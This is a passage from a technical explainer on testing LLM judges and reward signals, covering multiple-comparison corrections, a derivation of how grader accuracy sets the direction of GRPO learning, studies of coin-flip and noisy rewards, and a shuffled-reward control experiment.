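If the team wants to test all 20 judge prompts on the full data, it can correct the significance threshold instead. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. The Holm procedure, which *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* uses, gives the same protection against any false positive but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the four smallest p-values are as follows.

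| p-value | Below 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Signal |
| 0.0026 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | Signal |
| 0.011 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | Not established |
| 0.030 | Yes | 0.0025 | Not reached | Not established |

Four prompts pass without a correction, two pass with the Holm correction, and one passes with the Bonferroni correction. In a real case, *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 400 labelled items to compare strategies for reducing judge bias. One improvement had a p-value of 0.012, which is below the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.010.

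These corrections protect against false positives but leave the winner's measured J too high. They also require more data. By the calculation in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by 2.11. For 20 tests, the factor is about 1.9. When all the judges score the same candidates, their errors are usually correlated, so the max-t method described for best-of-N curves needs a smaller correction than Bonferroni.

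The same applies to choosing N from a best-of-N curve. A team that tries 20 judge prompts at six values of N has 120 combinations to account for. Testing the chosen combination on separate data avoids selection bias however many combinations the team tried, but the same data can serve this purpose only once. If the team changes the prompt after a disappointing result and tests on the same data again, those data have become part of the selection.

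## Whether improvement in training shows that a reward is informative

Some models improve in training even when the rewards are coin flips. If a team tests a grader by training a model on its scores, a rise in the model's true accuracy on new problems therefore does not show that the reward was informative.

Most of the evidence comes from GRPO, a training method that compares several candidates for each prompt. A candidate's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes candidates with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every candidate in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

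### J and the direction of learning

The best argument for the test is a derivation by Rad and colleagues. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and a pass/fail grader passes correct answers at rate a and incorrect answers at rate b. Let J = a − b.

1. In a large group, the average score is the overall pass rate, π = b + pJ, and the standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)). The average advantage of correct candidates therefore exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/√(π(1 − π)).
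2. Let z be the log-odds of a correct answer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Reinforcing a correct candidate raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and reinforcing an incorrect one lowers z in proportion to p. After weighting each kind by its advantage and its frequency, the average change in z is proportional to p(1 − p) × J/√(π(1 − π)).
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p changes at a rate proportional to

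J × p²(1 − p)² / √(π(1 − π)).

J is the only factor in the rate that can be negative, so accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if J is negative. If J is zero, the rewards don't raise or lower accuracy on average. Noise that leaves J above zero only slows learning. For example, when p is 0.3, flipping 30% of a perfect grader's verdicts reduces J to 0.4 and learning to 37% of its original speed. The rate is also zero when p is 0, so a model that never solves a prompt can't learn from it, however good the grader is.

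Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight candidates per prompt. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | Incorrect programs that passed | Correct programs that failed | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
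| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the speed also depends on the overall pass rate. When few candidates are correct, a grader that passes no wrong ones has a lower standard deviation of scores, which makes its advantages larger. Rad and colleagues instead relate the difference to a result about the last stage of training. That result implies that the grader that never fails a correct program should do better, but it did worse here.

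Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment does not show that noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. Rad and colleagues make no claim about what accuracy the noisy runs would have reached with more training.

### Gains from coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that should have taught it little. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

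| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a label chosen for being wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A team that judged a reward by whether the model improved in training would have approved the coin-flip reward. But the improvement depended heavily on the model. Spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, so Shao and colleagues advise testing any new reward on several model families.

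Part of this evidence has since weakened. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the labels that had been selected as incorrect and removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because their labels were correct. Training on the remaining labels did no better than rewarding the format alone. This does not affect the coin-flip result, which used no labels.

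*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied coin-flip rewards more closely. The researchers used two checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after a more specialised stage had begun. They had each checkpoint write candidate answers to 500 arithmetic problems, then trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers, with the same random rewards. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times and tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

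| Checkpoint that wrote the candidates | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0% was exceptional. In the same row, nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting accuracy, and the median run lost 2 points. In the last row, however, the published scores give a 95% interval of about 5 to 22 points for the mean gain, so even averaging many runs would not have shown that the reward was noise.

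Some of these changes are in how the models present answers. A model may answer the question and then invent another one, and the scoring program may read a number from the invented part. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and got worse during training, while the later one still improved, from 14.5% to about 39%.

### Rival explanations

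Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from spurious rewards to clipping, a GRPO rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, there is no incentive to raise a probability of 0.01 above 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. They argue that clipping therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, and training on spurious rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%.

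This habit cannot explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code stayed as accurate as before, using code every time would raise accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the coin-flip gain. Clipping is not essential either, since Mao and colleagues left it out of the 16-run experiment.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of this in Qwen2.5. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it found that only correct rewards produced lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, also fit this explanation. Correct labels had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between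 −0.4 and 4.5 points. But Mao and colleagues generated their arithmetic problems from templates, so remembered answers are unlikely to explain the gains they found.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account and argues that random rewards harm more accurate models less, because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced by chance. This can't be the full explanation, because Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints responded differently to identical candidates and rewards. The evidence for that difference is limited, though, because only one of six planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and it concerned the size of the change in accuracy, not its direction.

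Mao and colleagues propose that random updates can bring out abilities the model has but rarely uses, if the prompt indicates the task. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, 16 of 32 runs changed by more than 10 points, and the best rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, none changed that much. However, the average run with the instruction got slightly worse, so the experiment shows that the prompt makes large changes more likely, but not that random rewards reliably help.

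### Why noise can change average accuracy

These results are compatible with Rad and colleagues' derivation. With fair coin flips, any pattern of rewards in a group is as likely as its opposite, which would reverse every advantage. The average push is therefore zero, as J = 0 implies. But each group still pushes the model in some direction, and hundreds of these pushes can add up to a large change in a single run.

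Random updates can also change average accuracy. Suppose they are equally likely to raise or lower a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 1. A model that starts at 11.9% accuracy ends at either 26.9% or 4.7%, for an average of 15.8%. A model that starts at 88.1% falls to 84.2% on average. Rad and colleagues' formula leaves out this effect because the effect depends on the square of the step size, which they assume is small. In real models, the size and direction of the effect also depend on which abilities the random updates disturb.

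### A shuffled-reward control

One can test whether a reward is informative by training once on the real rewards and once on the same rewards shuffled among the candidates, then comparing the results. This is a better test than comparing accuracy before and after training.

1. Start several runs from the same model, with different random seeds.
2. In half of them, give each candidate its own score. In the other half, shuffle the scores among the candidates for each prompt before calculating advantages, and do this afresh at every step.
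3. Keep everything else the same, and measure every run's final accuracy on problems with trusted labels.
4. Compare the two sets of final accuracies with a permutation test that treats each run as one observation.

If scores are unrelated to the candidates within each prompt, shuffling them within each prompt does not change the distribution of the first update. The updated models then have the same distribution with or without shuffling, and so do their next candidates, scores and updates. The same reasoning applies to every later update, so the final accuracies also have the same distribution. Clipping, memorised answers and hidden abilities affect shuffled and unshuffled training equally, so they can't make these distributions differ.

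Shuffling is a better control than coin flips because it preserves the number of passes in each group. Suppose a grader passes 5% of candidates at random. With eight candidates per prompt, all eight fail in 66% of groups, and those groups produce no update from the reward. With fair coin flips, all eight scores are the same in under 1% of groups, so the coin-flip runs would drift much more than runs on the grader's own scores.

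The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs in each arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six results, so even complete separation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. With four runs in each arm, the minimum is 1/70, or 0.014. Mao and colleagues provide a similar comparison for the earlier OLMo-2 checkpoint. Four runs with correct rewards ended between 61.5% and 90.5%, while eight with coin flips ended between 2% and 13%. That separation has a one-sided p-value of 1/495, or 0.002, although the two arms also differed in one other training setting.

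Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. The final accuracies in the last row of the 16-run experiment had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 40 runs in each arm. Testing the grader on labelled candidates takes far fewer resources, so the training experiment makes sense mainly when the team wants to know whether a signal is strong enough to train on.

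Beating the shuffled control shows that the scores depend on something in the candidates that helps accuracy, but this may only be the answer format. To check for a signal beyond format, the team can shuffle scores only among candidates with the same format. The checksum grader is also a difficult case because it gives the same text the same score every time, so training would repeatedly reinforce arbitrary answers. If every run used the same few prompts, more seeds would not average out the resulting chance effects on accuracy.

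A fall in accuracy does not prove that the reward was noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The model's score on real unit tests rose from 0.487 to 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the unit-test score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the tests themselves. There was only one training run for each judge.

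### Noisy rewards and the number of candidates per prompt

More candidates per prompt make each update more precise. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the random part of an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√G for G candidates, while J determines the average part. For coin-flip rewards, Mao and colleagues calculate that the variance of the update from one prompt is about 1.76 times as large with four candidates as with eight. In a small experiment, 5 of 15 coin-flip runs with four candidates gained more than 10 points, and none of the 15 with eight did. But a much larger exploratory experiment showed almost no difference (11.4% against 10.9%), so the effect of the number of candidates on these gains remains unclear.

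Sampling more candidates doesn't average out an error that all of them share, as with the correlated verifier errors that Xin measured. But shared errors are not always the most harmful. Plesner and colleagues sometimes reversed all the scores in a group at once. Reversing groups at rate q leaves the average advantage at 1 − 2q times its clean value, so the average update still points in the right direction when q is below one half. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883, compared with 0.884 with clean rewards. Reversing individual candidates' scores at the same rate gave 0.863, perhaps because this scrambles the order within a group, but that result comes from only two runs.

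With whole-group reversals, the average loss was under 1 point at rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar tolerance for wrong reference answers. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, test performance stayed close to the clean result in most of the seven combinations of model and subject.

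Zhu and Kang instead found that errors in the reference answers lowered accuracy and that more training did not close the gap. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 candidates per prompt, accuracy fell steadily as they added wrong reference answers, by 1.5% when 10% were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. They saw no further improvement after three passes through the data. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written examples of questions turned into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

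The kind of error probably explains much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the errors tended to cancel over training. A wrong reference answer instead causes the same error every time. Every correct candidate on that prompt fails, and if 40% of the incorrect ones match the wrong answer, J is −0.4. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer and inactive if it never does. When the label is inactive, all candidates fail and the prompt is merely wasted.

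A dataset can therefore have a positive J overall but a negative J on some prompts. Rad and colleagues' derivation treats one prompt at a time, so it does not determine how the opposing effects of training on prompts with positive and negative J combine on new problems. Sampling more candidates for a prompt with an active wrong label only makes training push the model towards the wrong answer more consistently.
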